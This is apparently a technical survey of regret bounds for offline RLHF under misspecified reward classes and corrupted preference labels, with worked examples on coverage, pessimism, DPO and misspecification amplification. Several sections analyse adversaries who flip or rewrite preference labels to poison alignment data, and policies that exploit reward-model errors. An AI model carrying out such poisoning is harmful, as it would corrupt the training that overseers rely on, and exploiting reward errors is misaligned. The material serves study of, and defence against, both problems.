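# Regret bounds for offline RLHF with misspecified reward classes and corrupted preference labels

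## What does a regret bound for offline RLHF promise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. In offline RLHF, those judgements are a fixed set collected before training. A regret bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the trained model can be than some competitor. The limit depends on the number of comparisons, the size of the family of reward functions the learner searches, and how thoroughly the comparisons cover the kind of response the competitor gives.

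Regret bounds for offline RLHF usually assume that the family of reward functions contains the true one and that every label is drawn from a known model of human choice. Both assumptions are false to some degree, because reward models are neural networks of finite size and annotators get tired, disagree and occasionally lie. Researchers who study misspecified reward classes and corrupted labels want to know how much the guarantee weakens compared with the case where both assumptions hold, and in particular which part of the added regret would remain however much data they collected.

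### From comparisons to a policy

A policy π, such as a language model, maps a prompt x to a probability distribution π(·|x) over responses. The data come from a reference policy π_ref, typically a model already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. For each of n prompts sampled from a distribution ρ, π_ref independently generates two responses, a and b, and an annotator marks the better one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this setup in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, while other authors let the pairs come from any fixed distribution.

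To connect labels with rewards, nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model. With r⋆ for the true reward, it reads

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r⋆(x,a) − r⋆(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. This probability depends only on the gap, so adding 7 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons identify only reward differences. Those differences are enough to choose among responses to the same prompt.

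The learner now fixes a reward class R, the set of reward functions it can choose from, and takes the member under which the observed labels are most probable (maximum likelihood):

r̂ = the r in R that maximizes Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, winnerᵢ) − r(xᵢ, loserᵢ)).

If the reward class is linear, r(x,a) = ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩ for a known feature vector φ (in practice, often the last hidden layer of a pretrained model), and the fit is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The second stage finds a policy that scores well under r̂, usually with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_ref to keep the policy close to it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two stages by fitting the policy itself to the comparisons, with a constant times log(π/π_ref) serving as the reward.

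The discussion so far treats a response as a single action that ends the episode. Such one-step problems are called contextual bandits, and they are the standard simplification for language models. When annotators instead compare trajectories, which are sequences of H actions with an environment reacting in between, the data must cover whole trajectories. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) construct a problem where a coverage coefficient of C per step becomes C^H for the trajectory. They also prove that per-step coverage alone is not enough for any algorithm to drive the regret to zero, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

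### Regret and coverage

Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy: sample a prompt from ρ, sample a response from π, read off r⋆. The regret, or suboptimality gap, of the learned policy π̂ against a comparator policy π⋆ is

J(π⋆) − J(π̂).

The comparator need not be optimal. A good bound holds for every comparator at once, but its right-hand side depends on the comparator. It therefore guarantees that π̂ performs nearly as well as an excellent policy only to the extent that the data contain evidence about what that policy does.

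The amount of such evidence is what a coverage coefficient measures. The version that Huang and colleagues use is

C = E[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)], with x from ρ and a from π.

Suppose there is a single prompt, and the reference policy gives a particular response 1% of the time. A policy that always gives this response has a ratio of 1/0.01 on it, so C = 100. The reference policy itself has C = 1, which is the minimum. A policy that follows the reference half the time and gives the rare response the other half has C = 25.75. The value of 100 reflects how little the learner can know about the rare response, which appears only about 20 times among the 2,000 responses in 1,000 comparisons.

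A guarantee has *single-policy coverage* if C refers only to the comparator, and *all-policy coverage* if the bound contains the largest C over all policies the learner might output. Suppose the reference policy gives some response to our one prompt with probability one in a million. If the learner can output any policy, the all-policy coefficient is at least a million, regardless of the comparator. Huang and colleagues call the single-policy version the gold standard and note that algorithms that simply maximize the fitted reward typically get only the all-policy version. Methods like DPO have the same limitation, since *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline contrastive methods converge to the optimal policy if and only if a global coverage condition holds.

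C can overstate the difficulty, because it takes no account of the reward class. If all rewards in R agree on how good the rare response is once they agree on the common ones, then nobody needs to see the rare response. Zhan and colleagues therefore define a coefficient relative to the class, which *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) restates for prompts and responses. For each r in R, let Δ be its error on a pair, that is, the true reward difference minus the difference under r. The coefficient is the largest value over R (or zero, if that is larger) of

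(mean of Δ when a comes from π and b from a baseline policy) / (root mean square of Δ on the data).

If the baseline is π_ref and the data are pairs from π_ref, this ratio is at most √C by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It can be much smaller, and it is zero when π equals the baseline.

For linear rewards the same idea becomes a statement about directions in feature space. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, form the covariance matrix Σ of the feature differences in the data and measure coverage by

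‖Σ^(−1/2) (E[φ(x, π⋆(x))] − v)‖,

where v is a reference vector that the analyst may choose (and where a small multiple of the identity goes into Σ if the matrix isn't invertible). The number is large if the comparator's average features point in a direction along which the compared responses rarely differ. The role of v looks like a technicality until one tries to do without it. Suppose there are two responses with features (1,1) and (1,0). Every comparison between them varies the second coordinate and leaves the first untouched, so with v = 0 the coefficient of the first response has no finite limit, although the data answer the only question that matters, which of the two is better. Set v to the features of the second response and the coefficient drops to 1 or less. Since comparisons reveal only differences, coverage has to be coverage of differences too.

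### A fit that fails and a cautious one that succeeds

Zhu and colleagues also give an example where maximum likelihood leads to a bad policy even though the reward class contains the true reward, the labels are uncorrupted, and the data cover the best response. The example has four responses, no meaningful prompts, and linear rewards with true parameter θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The data consist of n − 1 comparisons between a₁ and a₂ and one comparison between a₂ and a₃.

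| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Fitted reward if a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The response a₂ is a full point worse than a₃, but under Bradley–Terry it is still preferred in their one comparison with probability 0.27. If that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as the first coordinate of θ grows, and only the cap on the length of θ (2 in this example) limits that growth. The last column shows the resulting fit for large n. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks a₁, whose true reward is 1.0 below that of a₄. Zhu and colleagues give a conservative lower bound of 0.1 on the expected regret for every n > 1.

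The design is contrived, because it includes exactly one comparison between a₂ and a₃ however large n is. If their share of the data stayed fixed, the fit would eventually correct itself. But a language model can produce many responses that annotators compared once or never, and a policy that maximizes r̂ tends to choose those whose rewards r̂ overestimates most.

Coverage is also good here when measured by features. The feature-covariance coefficient is close to 1, because the features of a₄ are exactly those of a₁ minus those of a₂, and n − 1 labels measure this difference. The ratio coefficient C is still infinite for a policy that gives a₄, because no annotator ever saw a₄. The data contain the information needed to find the best response, but maximum likelihood followed by greedy maximization fails to use it.

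*Pessimism* is the standard remedy. The learner doesn't commit to r̂. It keeps every reward function in R that explains the labels nearly as well as r̂ does, rates each policy by the least favourable of these, and outputs the policy with the best rating. In the example the true reward stays in this set with high probability, and under it a₁ and a₂ are worth −0.9 and −1, so their ratings can be no higher than that. The rating of a₄ depends only on the well-measured second coordinate and lies within order 1/√n of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues accordingly get a regret of order 1/√n for the pessimistic policy, on the same data that defeat the greedy one. (They also suggest that the usual penalty for leaving π_ref is a rough substitute for pessimism. Huang and colleagues dispute this for the KL divergence, which they find too weak.)

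The underlying problem does not depend on linear features. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset is a single comparison, in which the best response beats the middle one. Any policy that never gives the middle response minimizes the DPO loss, however it splits the probability between the other two. A policy that gives the best and worst responses half the time each therefore fits the data perfectly.

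### The bound when nothing is wrong

Assume *realizability*: the true reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, lies in R. Assume also that the labels follow Bradley–Terry and that rewards are bounded. Zhan and colleagues then prove a bound for a pessimistic algorithm and a general reward class. For one-step problems and a finite class with |R| members, with √C standing in for their smaller coefficient, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ

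J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ c · κ · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where c is a universal constant. Up to constants, then, the regret is of order √(C·log|R|/n).

The n under the root gives the usual statistical rate, so halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. C is the comparator's coefficient alone, and a comparator with C = 100 requires a hundred times as much data as one with C = 1 for the same accuracy. The logarithm of |R| appears because a wrong candidate is more likely to fit the labels by chance when there are more candidates. Squaring the size of the class only doubles the data requirement. For infinite classes, a covering-type count replaces |R|, and for linear rewards in d dimensions its logarithm is about d, up to log factors.

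κ is the factor most easily forgotten. It is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences, and it enters because a flat stretch of σ makes different gaps look alike. With rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 5. With rewards between 0 and 10 it is about 22,000: a response that is better by 10 wins 99.995% of the time, one that is better by 9 wins 99.988%, and telling these apart from yes-or-no labels takes a vast number of them. Treating κ as a constant is legitimate as mathematics, since it doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with the reward range.

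If C = 100, there are a million candidate rewards between 0 and 1, and the target regret is 0.1, the formula gives about 138,000 comparisons without κ and about 3.6 million with it. These figures set c to 1 and ignore δ.

Zhu and colleagues had earlier proved that, in the linear case, their pessimistic policy has regret of order √(d/n) times the feature-covariance coefficient, again with a factor exponential in the reward range. They also show that, for large enough n, no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case over linear problems with a given coefficient. Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √((C − 1)/n) for large n, where C is the maximum density ratio rather than the average. So, at least in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage.

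Not every pessimistic method attains the √(C/n) rate. Liu, Lu and colleagues replace the set of plausible rewards with a penalty that is much easier to implement. The penalty weight they choose does not depend on coverage, and with it the bound grows like C/√n, which is ten times as large as √(C/n) when C = 100.

In the guarantee of Zhan and colleagues, the coefficient is zero when the comparator is the baseline policy, so the right-hand side is zero too. With high probability, then, offline training under these assumptions can't make the model worse than the baseline, and π_ref is a natural choice of baseline. The argument needs realizability, which keeps the true reward among the candidates that the pessimistic learner considers.

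### The part that does not shrink

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues extend their early estimation bound to rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters. The extended bound has an additive term, proportional to the curvature of the reward function, that does not shrink as n goes to infinity. They leave open whether this term can be removed. Zhan and colleagues prove a regret bound that covers nonlinear classes and has no such term, so the term came from the method of proof.

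With a misspecified class or corrupted labels, there can be a leftover that comes from the problem. The bounds then take the form

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ c · √(C·log|R|/n) + error floor,

with κ absorbed into c, and with C replaced by the all-policy coefficient for algorithms that need it. The error floor is whatever remains as n goes to infinity. In the results above it is zero. Otherwise it can depend on the approximation error ε (the distance from r⋆ to the nearest member of R), on the fraction α of comparisons that someone may have altered, or on the rate q at which labels flip at random, and in many of the bounds C multiplies it as well. Four times the data halves the first term and leaves the second where it was.

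## How are a wrong reward class and corrupted labels measured?

Error floors are expressed in terms of ε, α or q, but the definitions of these symbols vary between theorems. Depending on the norm, a reward class with ε = 0.01 may be nearly perfect or contain no useful reward function. An α of 0.05 may refer to labels corrupted by careless annotators or by an attacker who has read the whole dataset.

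### Pointwise and average error

Take a reward function r in the class R and write e(x,a) = r(x,a) − r⋆(x,a) for its error on a response. The class has *pointwise misspecification* ε if some member satisfies |e(x,a)| ≤ ε on every prompt and response. It has *average misspecification* ε if some member satisfies

√(E[e(x,a)²]) ≤ ε, with x from ρ and a from π_ref.

A class that passes the first test also passes the second, with the same ε. However, a class can pass the second test and fail the first by a wide margin, as Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show for regression on numerical labels in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. In a one-prompt version of their construction, the reference policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 samples. Reward function A is off by 0.01 on every response, too high on some and too low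 on others. Reward function B is exact except on the rare response, which it overrates by 1. Both have a root-mean-square error of 0.01, but for a policy that always gives the rare response, the error is 0.01 under A and 1 under B. The data would usually not reveal the problem, because 1,000 comparisons have only an 18% chance of including the rare response.

If R contains only B, its average misspecification is 0.01 and its pointwise misspecification is 1. In general, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/√p on a response that π_ref gives with probability p. For a policy that always gives this response to our one prompt, C is 1/p, so the error can reach ε√C.

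Amortila and colleagues prefer the pointwise measure because it guarantees that at least one member of the class stays accurate under whatever distribution the learned policy induces. It also matches the norm usually used in approximation theorems for neural networks. The average measure has the advantage that data from π_ref provide direct evidence about it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call it arguably the most common way to formulate the mismatch between a reward model and the true reward. They apply it to an already fitted reward model, so their value includes statistical error from finite n as well as error from the limits of the class.

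Pointwise error can also be too strict, for example when a class fits badly only on a handful of responses that no sensible policy would give. For a setting where the learner observes rewards, Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, use an intermediate measure. They fix a collection of weight functions w, each of which shifts the data towards some other distribution. In a one-step problem, their error is the largest value of |E[w(x,a)·e(x,a)]| over the collection, plus the error in the estimated value of the best response. Under mild conditions on the weights, this is at most three times the pointwise error. It can be much smaller, since a poorly fitted response counts only if some w gives it substantial weight. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel, because they are averaged without being squared. However, the analyst has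 to specify in advance which distributions matter.

### Errors that depend only on the prompt

Suppose a reward function overrates every response to one difficult prompt by exactly 5. By either measure above this looks like a serious error, but it has no effect on the learned policy, since only reward differences matter for comparisons and for the choice of response. A KL penalty makes no difference to this. With penalty weight β, the best policy under r is

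π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to all rewards for x multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, solve the formula for the reward and get β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). DPO keeps only the first term because the second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, however large it is.

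The sensible convention is therefore to subtract from e the prompt-only term that minimizes its norm, then take the norm of what remains. For pointwise error, this gives half the largest error in the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt. For average error, it gives the root-mean-square error in that difference when both responses are drawn independently from π_ref, divided by √2. From here on, ε means the error after this subtraction. Huang, Block and colleagues don't subtract anything, and they acknowledge that their measure may not be the tightest.

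### Who corrupts the labels, and how

An uncorrupted label can favour the worse response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by 1 still loses 27% of its comparisons by chance. *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning policies that generate actions by diffusion, reserves the term "corrupted" for inconsistencies that the assumed preference model doesn't account for, such as flips and annotator errors. Whether a label counts as corrupted therefore depends on the model, and if annotators were assumed to always pick the better response, the same 27% of labels would count as corrupted.

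The mildest kind of corruption is the *random flip*. Each label reverses with probability q, regardless of what it is about. If p is the true probability that a beats b, the observed probability is

(1 − q)·p + q·(1 − p) = q + (1 − 2q)·p.

Flipping each label with probability q moves every preference probability towards one half by the same proportion, and it does not change which response wins more often if q is below one half.

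In *independent contamination*, each label comes from the correct distribution with probability 1 − α and from an arbitrary one with probability α. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this model in *Square χPO*, taking it from Peter Huber's 1964 work. The arbitrary distribution can differ from one comparison to the next. For instance, it can favour long answers on medical prompts and match the correct distribution on all others. Random flips are the special case in which α = q and the arbitrary distribution is always the correct one reversed.

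In *adaptive contamination*, an attacker sees the finished dataset and then alters up to αn comparisons of their choice. Suppose that α = 0.05 and that 10 of 1,000 comparisons involve a certain rare response. Independent contamination, which selects comparisons at random, corrupts an average of 0.5 of these 10, whereas an adaptive attacker can alter up to 50 comparisons and so can corrupt all 10.

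Papers also differ in what the attacker can alter. Zhou, Wu and Orabona allow changes to labels only. So do Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, where the attacker reverses at most K labels. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let the attacker rewrite the compared trajectories as well. This attack is considerably stronger because it can distort the learner's estimate of what the data cover, so their algorithm begins with a robust estimate of the feature covariance.

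*Square χPO* and Mandal and colleagues both refer to Huber contamination or corruption, but *Square χPO* means the independent model, while Mandal and colleagues mean the adaptive one. The notation is also confusing, since Mandal and colleagues write ε for the corrupted fraction and α for a coverage coefficient.

| Work | Its name for the model | Who picks the comparisons | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
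| Zhou and colleagues, *Square χPO* | α-Huber corruption | chance, separately for each | label |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona | α-corruption | attacker who has seen the data | label |
| Yang and colleagues | label-flip attack | attacker with a budget of K = αn | label |
| Mandal and colleagues | Huber contamination | attacker who has seen the data | label and trajectories |

The difference affects which theorems carry over from one paper to another. A guarantee against an adaptive attacker also covers independent contamination if it allows slightly more than αn corrupted labels, because the number of contaminated labels fluctuates around αn. A guarantee against independent contamination may fail against an attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt. An impossibility result for the independent model, however, also applies to the adaptive model.

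Even within one model, α is a crude measure because it counts all altered labels equally. Yang and colleagues study DPO with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalization. In that setting, reversing a label changes that comparison's contribution to the gradient by β times the feature difference between its two responses, whatever the current parameters are. Flipping a label therefore has little effect on the gradient when the two responses have nearly identical features, and an attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels has reason to look for pairs whose features differ greatly.

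### Contaminated labels as a wrong model

Independent contamination is misspecification under another name. If the bad distribution prefers a to b with probability B, the observed preference probability is

p̃ = (1 − α)·p + α·B,

and it differs from the true one by α·|B − p|, which is at most α. The learner has honest draws from p̃ but fits them as if they came from p. So even if R contains the true reward, its predictions are only within α of the preferences that generate the labels. (No reward function need produce p̃ exactly.)

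Suppose that n is unlimited and the learner fits preference probabilities by least squares. The fit is at least as close to p̃ as the true preferences are, so it lies within α of p̃ and hence within 2α of the truth, in root mean square. The error bound behind *Square χPO* is of order √α. When α = 0.05, that is 0.22 rather than 0.10, ignoring constants. Zhou and colleagues expect that their bound can be improved in this way when the contamination is independent. The argument doesn't extend to an adaptive attacker, because the labels are then no longer independent draws from any fixed p̃.

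Regret is measured in rewards, so a shift in probability has to be converted to a shift in reward difference. If a response is preferred with probability p, then under Bradley–Terry its reward minus the other response's is log(p/(1 − p)). The table shows the effect when α = 0.05 and every bad label goes against that response, so that p̃ = 0.95·p.

| True probability of winning | Observed probability | True reward difference | Apparent difference | Shift |
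|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0 | −0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 2.944 | 2.225 | 0.719 |
| 0.99 | 0.9405 | 4.595 | 2.760 | 1.835 |
| 0.999 | 0.9491 | 6.907 | 2.925 | 3.982 |

The same 5% of bad labels lowers the apparent reward difference by 0.10 for an even match and by 0.72 for a response that wins 95% of the time. As the true advantage grows further, the apparent difference hardly changes, because the observed win probability can never exceed 0.95, which caps the apparent difference at 2.944.

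At α = 0.05, contamination can make the better response lose more often than it wins only if its true advantage is below 0.105. Distorting the size of an advantage without reversing it still does harm, because a reward class links the rewards of different responses. In a linear class, for example, understating one difference changes the parameters, which changes the predicted rewards even of responses with no corrupted labels.

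A small change in the preference probability p changes the reward difference by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. This factor is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 21 at p = 0.95. If reward differences can be as large as D, the factor is at most 2 + e^D + e^(−D), which is the κ from the bounds for clean data. An error in probability therefore produces an error in reward difference at most κ times as large. With α = 0.05, the product ακ is about 0.25 if D = 1 and about 1,100 if D = 10. The second bound is uninformative, because two reward differences between −10 and 10 can't be more than 20 apart.

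Zhou, Wu and Orabona note that this exponential factor appears in nearly all existing results, offline and online. They also report that one bound in an earlier version of the paper by Mandal and colleagues lacked the factor because of an error in the proof. The factor is a worst case over all pairs, so it overstates the damage when most comparisons are close.

In the opposite direction, a wrong reward class with pointwise error ε shifts preference probabilities by at most ε/2, because the error changes a reward difference by at most 2ε and the slope of σ is never more than 1/4. A class that is off by 0.1 everywhere therefore distorts the label probabilities no more than 5% contamination could, even though that much contamination can look like a reward error of several points.

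### What the data cannot reveal

Even unlimited data from independently contaminated labels determine only p̃. If the learner knows only that the contaminated share is at most α, the true probability can be anything between (p̃ − α)/(1 − α) and p̃/(1 − α), cut off at 0 and 1. With α = 0.05, an observed 0.9025 could be a true 0.95 with 5% of labels contaminated, all against the preferred response, or a true 0.9025 with no contamination. For an observed 0.95, the true reward difference could be 2.89 or any larger number, and the range is finite only because the learner caps rewards.

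This ambiguity produces an error floor even with only two responses. Suppose each wins half of the observed comparisons, again with α = 0.05. Either response could then be better by 0.105. A learner that picks one has a regret of 0.105 if the other is better by that amount, and a learner that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 0.053 in either case.

More assumptions can narrow the range. If labels flip at random with known probability q, the true probability is exactly (p̃ − q)/(1 − 2q). A structured reward class also helps, since a large dataset can show that no reward in the class fits. But we can't tell from a poor fit whether the class is wrong or the labels are corrupted.

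The same problem arises for individual labels, because a reversed label looks the same in the data as one from an annotator with unusual taste. Yang and colleagues assume a defender who has no clean labels and knows only an upper limit on the number of flips, and their method doesn't try to identify the flipped labels. Mandal and colleagues instead fit the reward to only the 1 − α share of comparisons that it fits best. Suppose we apply that rule to 1,000 uncorrupted comparisons between two responses, one of which wins 95% of the time. About 50 honest labels will favour the other response, about as many as the rule can discard when α = 0.05. Without them, the winner appears to win every time, and the fitted reward difference goes to the largest value the class allows.

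## Why does a small error on the data become a larger error in the policy?

If a reward class has pointwise misspecification ε, it contains a reward function whose optimal policy has regret at most 2ε, regardless of coverage. But even with unlimited data, the standard fit can return a different function, and the regret can then be about √C·ε, or 10ε when C = 100. This can happen because the fit minimizes error on responses from π_ref, while the trained policy may give mostly responses that π_ref rarely gives.

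### Splitting the regret

Let r̂ be the fitted reward, e = r̂ − r⋆ its error, and Ĵ(π) the expected fitted reward of a policy π. Adding and subtracting Ĵ(π⋆) and Ĵ(π̂) gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = −E_π⋆[e] + (Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)) + E_π̂[e].

- The *comparator error*, −E_π⋆[e], is positive if r̂ underrates what the comparator does.
- The *optimization gap*, Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂), is at most zero if π̂ maximizes the fitted reward over a set of policies that includes π⋆. With a KL penalty of weight β, it is at most β times the KL divergence of π⋆ from π_ref.
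- The *learned-policy error*, E_π̂[e], is positive if r̂ overrates what the learned policy does.

If |e| ≤ ε everywhere, the comparator error and the learned-policy error are each at most ε, which gives the bound of 2ε.

Errors that depend only on the prompt cancel here too, so *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) subtracts from each reward function its mean under π_ref on each prompt. The paper shows that a bound on the remaining mean squared error implies a regret bound, both for the policy that maximizes r̂ and for a pessimistic one. From here on, e has mean zero under π_ref on every prompt, and ‖e‖ is its root mean square on the data distribution.

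### Changing from the policy's distribution to the data's

The data tell us about ‖e‖, but the regret depends on the mean of e under π⋆ and π̂. For any policy π that gives only responses π_ref can give, reweighting connects the two:

E_π[e] = E_ref[(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) · e(x,a)],

where E_ref is the mean over prompts from ρ and responses from π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The mean square of the ratio π/π_ref under π_ref is the same as its mean under π, which is C. Hence

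|E_π[e]| ≤ √C(π) · ‖e‖.

Huang and colleagues use the same step in their analysis of inference-time alignment, with C expressed through the χ² divergence. Applying it to both policies, and using the fact that the optimization gap is at most zero, we get

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (√C(π⋆) + √C(π̂)) · ‖e‖.

If ‖e‖ settles near ε as n goes to infinity, the error floor is of order √C·ε, where C is the larger of the two coefficients. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, √C·ε is 0.5, which is half the reward range if rewards run from 0 to 1.

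Because e has mean zero under π_ref, we can subtract 1 from the ratio before applying Cauchy–Schwarz, which changes √C to √(C − 1). The comparator error is then zero when the comparator is π_ref. The learned-policy error remains, so a policy that maximizes r̂ can be worse than the model that training started from. Under realizability, the pessimistic algorithm of Zhan and colleagues prevents this with high probability.

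### Why the learned policy's error is the dangerous one

The comparator is fixed without using r̂, so there is no particular reason to expect r̂ to underestimate its reward. The learned policy is chosen because it scores highly under r̂, which is the sum of the true reward and the error. Maximizing this sum favours responses with a large positive error as well as those with a high true reward.

Suppose π_ref samples uniformly from 1,000 responses, each with a true reward of 0.5, and r̂ adds an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05 to each reward. The expected error is zero for a response chosen in advance, but about 0.16 for the response with the highest fitted reward. This overestimate causes no regret here because all the responses are equally good, so the optimization gap offsets it. But if one response were worse than the others by 0.1, it could still have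 the highest fitted reward because of its error, and choosing it would cause a regret of 0.1.

This is still far from the worst case. The policy that always gives the winning response has C = 1,000, so by Cauchy–Schwarz its error is at most √1000 · 0.05 ≈ 1.58. The error would approach this bound only if almost all of the squared error came from a single response and the policy chose that response.

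We can keep C(π⋆) small by comparing π̂ with a policy that the data cover well. C(π̂) is harder to know in advance because it depends on where r̂ happens to be too high, which is why bounds for greedy methods need all-policy coverage. A KL penalty reduces C(π̂) by keeping the policy near π_ref, to an extent that depends on the regularizer, but it does not correct the errors in r̂. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" for this reason.

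### What maximum likelihood converges to

Whether a low average error is dangerous depends on how the fitted reward distributes its error over responses. For n going to infinity, the average negative log-likelihood of a reward function r is the entropy of the labels, which doesn't depend on r, plus

E[KL(p⋆ ‖ p_r)],

where p⋆ and p_r are the probabilities that a beats b under the true reward and under r, and the mean is over the compared pairs. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to the member of R whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence on the data.

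If R contains the true reward, the smallest divergence is zero. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) covers the extreme case in which every response has its own reward parameter, and points out that the fitted reward then converges to the true reward and the regret of the policy that maximizes the fitted reward goes to zero.

If R doesn't contain the true reward, the smallest divergence is usually positive, and we can convert it to an error in reward. For a pair with true reward difference z⋆ and fitted difference z, the divergence lies between (z − z⋆)²/(2κ) and (z − z⋆)²/8, with κ as in the bounds for clean data. The fitted reward has a divergence no larger than that of the best member of the class, so

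‖e‖ ≤ (√κ/2) · ε,

whether ε is the pointwise or the average error. For rewards between 0 and 1 the factor √κ/2 is 1.13, so little changes compared with least squares. For rewards between 0 and 10 it is about 74. The general floor for maximum likelihood is thus of order √κ·√C·ε.

The closest member also depends on which pairs the annotators compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the same kind of projection, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. The reward class consists of the functions β·log(π/π_ref) for the policies π the model can represent. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and for large β every member of the class is approximately α·(1, −1, 0) for some number α.

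Suppose 98% of the comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1, and each of the other two pairs makes up 1%. The fit nearly reproduces the dominant pair's true gap of 1, with α = 0.91. The fitted rewards are then 0.91, −0.91 and 0, which rank the best response last. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, α is −0.43 and the best response ranks first. Both fits use the same reward class and unlimited uncorrupted labels. A policy that maximizes the reward fitted to the lopsided data has a regret of 1. When β is large, DPO moves the policy only slightly, but Gopalan and colleagues show that it still leaves the policy with a lower expected reward than the uniform policy it started from.

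### Two predictors with the same training error

The class in that example is poor, because no multiple of (1, −1, 0) comes close to the true rewards. Amortila and colleagues show that amplification does not disappear even if the class contains a function that is accurate everywhere. They study regression with numerical labels and squared loss, where the training inputs come from one distribution and the test inputs come from another. C is the largest ratio between the two densities.

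In their construction, the training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the labels are fair coin flips between 0 and 1, so the correct prediction is 1/2 for every input. The learner has to choose between two predictors, which correspond to reward functions A and B in the earlier one-prompt version:

- The *spread* predictor is too high by ε on every input.
- The *concentrated* predictor is exact except on the first 1/C of the interval, where it is too high by √C·ε.

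As in that version, the two predictors have the same training error. But if the concentrated predictor is off by slightly less than √C·ε, its training error is lower, and least squares with unlimited data selects it. If all test inputs then come from the first 1/C of the interval, its squared error is nearly C·ε², while the spread predictor's would have been ε².

With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the concentrated predictor can be off by 0.49 on 1% of the training inputs. Its root-mean-square training error is then 0.049, slightly below the spread predictor's 0.05. On the test inputs, its error is 0.49, almost ten times the spread predictor's.

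Amortila and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared training error of least squares is at most

3ε² + (56/3) · log(|R|/δ)/n,

and moving to the test distribution multiplies this by at most C. More data can make up for the factor C in the statistical part, but not in the misspecification part.

Amortila and colleagues call this growth in error *misspecification amplification*. It is surprising because a better predictor was available. They note that Ge and colleagues showed in 2023 that maximum likelihood can fail when the inputs shift and the model is wrong, but that result used a class that does not satisfy the pointwise condition. The lower bound of Amortila and colleagues applies only to learners that minimize the average training loss. Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, avoids the factor C in this setting.

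### The same example with comparisons

The decomposition of the regret and the Cauchy–Schwarz step don't depend on how the learner obtained r̂, so they hold unchanged for comparisons. Two features of the construction need to change. First, the true function is flat, so every policy is optimal and a bad prediction causes no regret. Second, the spread predictor is too high by the same amount everywhere. This error cancels in every comparison, so a learner with preference labels couldn't distinguish the predictor from the true function.

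Lee and colleagues study this cancellation for numerical rewards. They assume the true reward is a member of the class plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. For finite classes, their bound for regression on rewards contains a misspecification term, but their bound for regression on reward differences does not. Their theorems use squared loss and don't cover win-or-lose labels.

We can adapt the construction by making the spread predictor too high on some responses and too low on others, and by making the rare response a bad one. The table gives an example with one prompt, where C = 100 for the policy that always gives the rare response.

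| Response | Share of π_ref | True reward | Spread predictor | Concentrated predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, first half | 49.5% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Common, second half | 49.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Rare | 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

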